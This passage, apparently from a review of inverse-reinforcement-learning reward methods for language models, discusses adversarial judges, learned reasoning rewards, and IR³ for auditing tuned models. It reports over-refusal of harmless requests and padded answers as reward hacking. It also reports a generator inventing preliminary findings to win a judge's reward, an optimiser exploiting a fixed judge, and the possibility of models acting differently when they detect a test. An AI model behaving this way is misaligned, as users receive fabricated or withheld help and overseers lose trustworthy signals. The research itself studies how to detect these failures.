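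Cai and colleagues also removed one component at a time on DeepMath, using a smaller model that scored 41.3% with the full method. Removing the replay buffer lowered the score the most, to 35.4%. This fits the forgetting that Luo and colleagues found in adversarial IRL for control tasks. The score was 38.6% without the tie option and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so these last two drops could be noise.

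The critic was still useful after training. When it picked the winner of each pair in a knockout tournament between 16 answers from the same policy, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the next size up.

### Why a judge can replace a checker

The method of Bou and colleagues is simpler. Its judge is a separate model that reads one answer at a time and outputs a single token labeling it "reference" or "generated". The reward is the judge's probability for "reference" rather than the logit, which is unbounded and could make the updates very noisy. The judge is not given the generator's reasoning, and the generator never trains on the reference answers. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the generator, the program skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold.

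When a question has one right answer and the generator finds it a fraction c of the time, the ideal judge gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + c) and every wrong answer a probability of zero. The reward for the right answer falls from 1 towards ½ as the generator improves, but it always stays above the zero reward for a wrong answer, so the ideal judge ranks answers exactly as a checker would.

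When a question has several right answers, the generator learns which ones are more common in the references, along with the task. Suppose two expressions are both correct, the references use the first 90% of the time, and the generator uses each half the time. The ideal judge scores the first 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 and the second 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

Real judges also tended to give higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the truth. This can help because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, a checker scores them all zero and the generator learns nothing from the question, but a judge can still score the closest answer higher. Bou and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the judge's 14-point lead over the checker on the molecular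 task.

The judge's leads on the other two tasks are within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the judge, because its runs lasted longer than the checker's. The judge's size mattered a great deal. On the coding task, the generator reached 71.8% with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion.

The method is mainly meant to train models on text that no program can check. In one experiment, the generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. Biomedical researchers who saw each one next to the real abstract picked the generated abstract as the real one 55% of the time. They made the same mistake 21% to 37% of the time with abstracts from three leading commercial models. A panel of five language models made it 35% of the time with the generator's abstracts, and at most 4% of the time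 with those from any other method.

Many of the later abstracts cited preliminary findings. The generator had seen only the title, so it must have invented them. Real abstracts do cite such findings, so the judge's reward favoured the inventions. A reward learned this way measures how closely the text resembles the references, and it can rise while the text becomes less honest.

An optimiser can exploit a judge that is reused without further training. On a related task, Bou and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a fixed judge. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of 128 generated abstracts ended up being about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, the abstracts were varied and in the right field. The fixed judge had never been trained as a discriminator, so this isn't a direct test of a frozen recovered reward, but an optimiser could exploit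 one in the same way.

### Reusing a reward for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts AIRL to learn a reward from full worked solutions and tests that reward in several roles. The discriminator can score every token of a solution, every fifteenth token, or only the last. With the best of these options for each combination of model and data set, the trained models beat imitation in seven of nine combinations.

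Denser rewards gave more detailed feedback but often made training unstable. On grade-school maths problems, a model with seven billion parameters reached 85.8% with one score per solution but only 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% for imitation.

The learned reward also helped choose among finished solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions was better than picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The model that had reached 38.4% gained the most, 17 points, but remained well below imitation. Rewards learned with two other language models also improved the choice among solutions from a model trained by imitation in all 18 combinations tested, including those where the reward came from a different subject.

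To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best case, the drop came within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The stronger evidence is that it came within one token in up to 65.8% of solutions, compared with 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had trained on expert solutions with errors deliberately added, so mistakes that a model makes naturally may be harder to find.

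### Reconstructing the reward behind a tuned model

The recovered reward can be discarded after training if the goal is only a better model, but it is needed to inspect a model. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) made an early attempt at such inspection in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using AIRL to explain a model that summarises news articles. They averaged the learned reward over different kinds of words and found, for instance, that possessive pronouns scored highly. But the policy trained on this reward wrote far worse summaries than the original model, scoring 14.21 against 42.80 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. Since the reward didn't reproduce the model's behaviour, it is weak evidence about what the model favours.

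In *IR3* (February 2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues include reproduction in their test. They study models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses and then guides the training. This tuning can produce reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what people wanted, for example by padding its answers. Their method, IR³, tries to reconstruct the reward from samples of the model before and after tuning.

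With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal tuned model is

π_E(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R*(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before tuning and R* is the reward model's score. For each prompt, a new network sees one response from the tuned model and four from the original. It gives each response a score and learns to pick out the tuned model's response through a softmax over the scores. The ideal score is log(π_E/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, which equals R*/β plus another constant. This amounts to a single round of V-IRL with the original model as the starting density.

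An auditor who can read token probabilities from both models could compute the same log ratio without training anything, as the SPIN sum does. Training the separate network requires only samples, and the auditor can then examine its internals.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on models they had tuned with five known reward models. The reconstructed reward ranked two responses in the same order as the true reward in 84% to 88% of cases, and the rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. They then used the reconstructed rewards to train new models, starting from the original model.

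The paper reports that these models recovered 96% to 99% of the improvement in true reward from tuning, but its own averages give 94%. The true reward was 2.15 before tuning, 4.55 after it and 4.41 for the new models, so they recovered 2.26 of the 2.40 points gained. The paper also reports that scores on two capability tests, MMLU and GSM8K, stayed within 0.5% of the tuned model's. This is true for four of the five reward models, but with the fifth, both scores were 0.6 points lower than the tuned model's.

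By the same calculation, imitating the tuned model's responses recovered 68% of the gain. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the tuned model's responses over the original's without a separate reward network, recovered 99%. The explicit reward is therefore unnecessary if the aim is to copy the tuned model. Beigi and colleagues accept this and justify the reward by its further uses.

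### Looking for reward hacking

The last layer of the reconstructed reward is linear, so if its inputs can be split into a sum, the reward can be too. IR³ splits them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each active feature then raises or lowers the reward by a known amount.

To find suspicious features, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 responses already known to be hacks. It flags a feature if the feature's average contribution to the reward on these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For example, if a feature usually adds 0.10 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but adds 0.25 on the hacked responses, it is three standard deviations above its usual level and is flagged.

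In a model that wrote overlong answers, IR³ flagged 22 features. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, these fell into wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging phrases. The total contribution of the flagged features was then used to detect hacked responses, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91 in three settings. Simple rules designed for each setting scored 0.58 to 0.79 and did best on the overlong answers, where length itself is a good clue.

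Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than the feature descriptions alone, because it shows that penalizing the flagged features changes the behaviour they are supposed to describe.

### What a reconstruction says about a model's goals

IR³ reconstructs the difference between an original model and its tuned version, so it can't detect what the original learned to favour unless tuning made that preference stronger or weaker. If both models flatter users 60% of the time, the log ratio for flattery is zero and flattery doesn't appear in the reconstruction. If tuning reduced flattery from 60% to 40%, the reconstruction would contain a penalty on flattery, even though the tuned model still flatters users quite often.

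A recovered reward also describes only the model's behaviour on the sampled prompts. If the model behaves differently in rare situations, or when it detects a test, the network has no examples of that behaviour to learn from. The high correlations with the true reward don't address this, because they come from models with no hidden behaviour for the method to find.

The features belong to the reconstruction network, which has about 98 million parameters and is separate from the tuned model. A feature for hedging phrases shows that hedging helps predict which model wrote a response, but not that the tuned model contains a matching feature or plans its answers in order to hedge. Since behaviour alone can't distinguish goals from mistakes, a mistake that tuning made more common would look like something the model had learned to value.

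In the tests, the log ratio had a clear meaning because a known reward had produced the tuned model. But developers often combine imitation, several reward models and other kinds of training. The network can still learn the log ratio between the models before and after such training, but that ratio may not correspond to any reward the developers used, and the model may not be pursuing it as a goal. The ratio still summarizes what the training changed, and an auditor can compare that with what the developers intended.

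Even then, IR³ needs examples of the problem it is meant to detect. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for unanticipated hacks. Without examples, an auditor could still read through the features with the largest contributions, but would have to recognise a bad one on sight. A fair test of this would be to tune a model on a reward with a hidden flaw and give the reconstructed reward to people who don't know what the flaw is.
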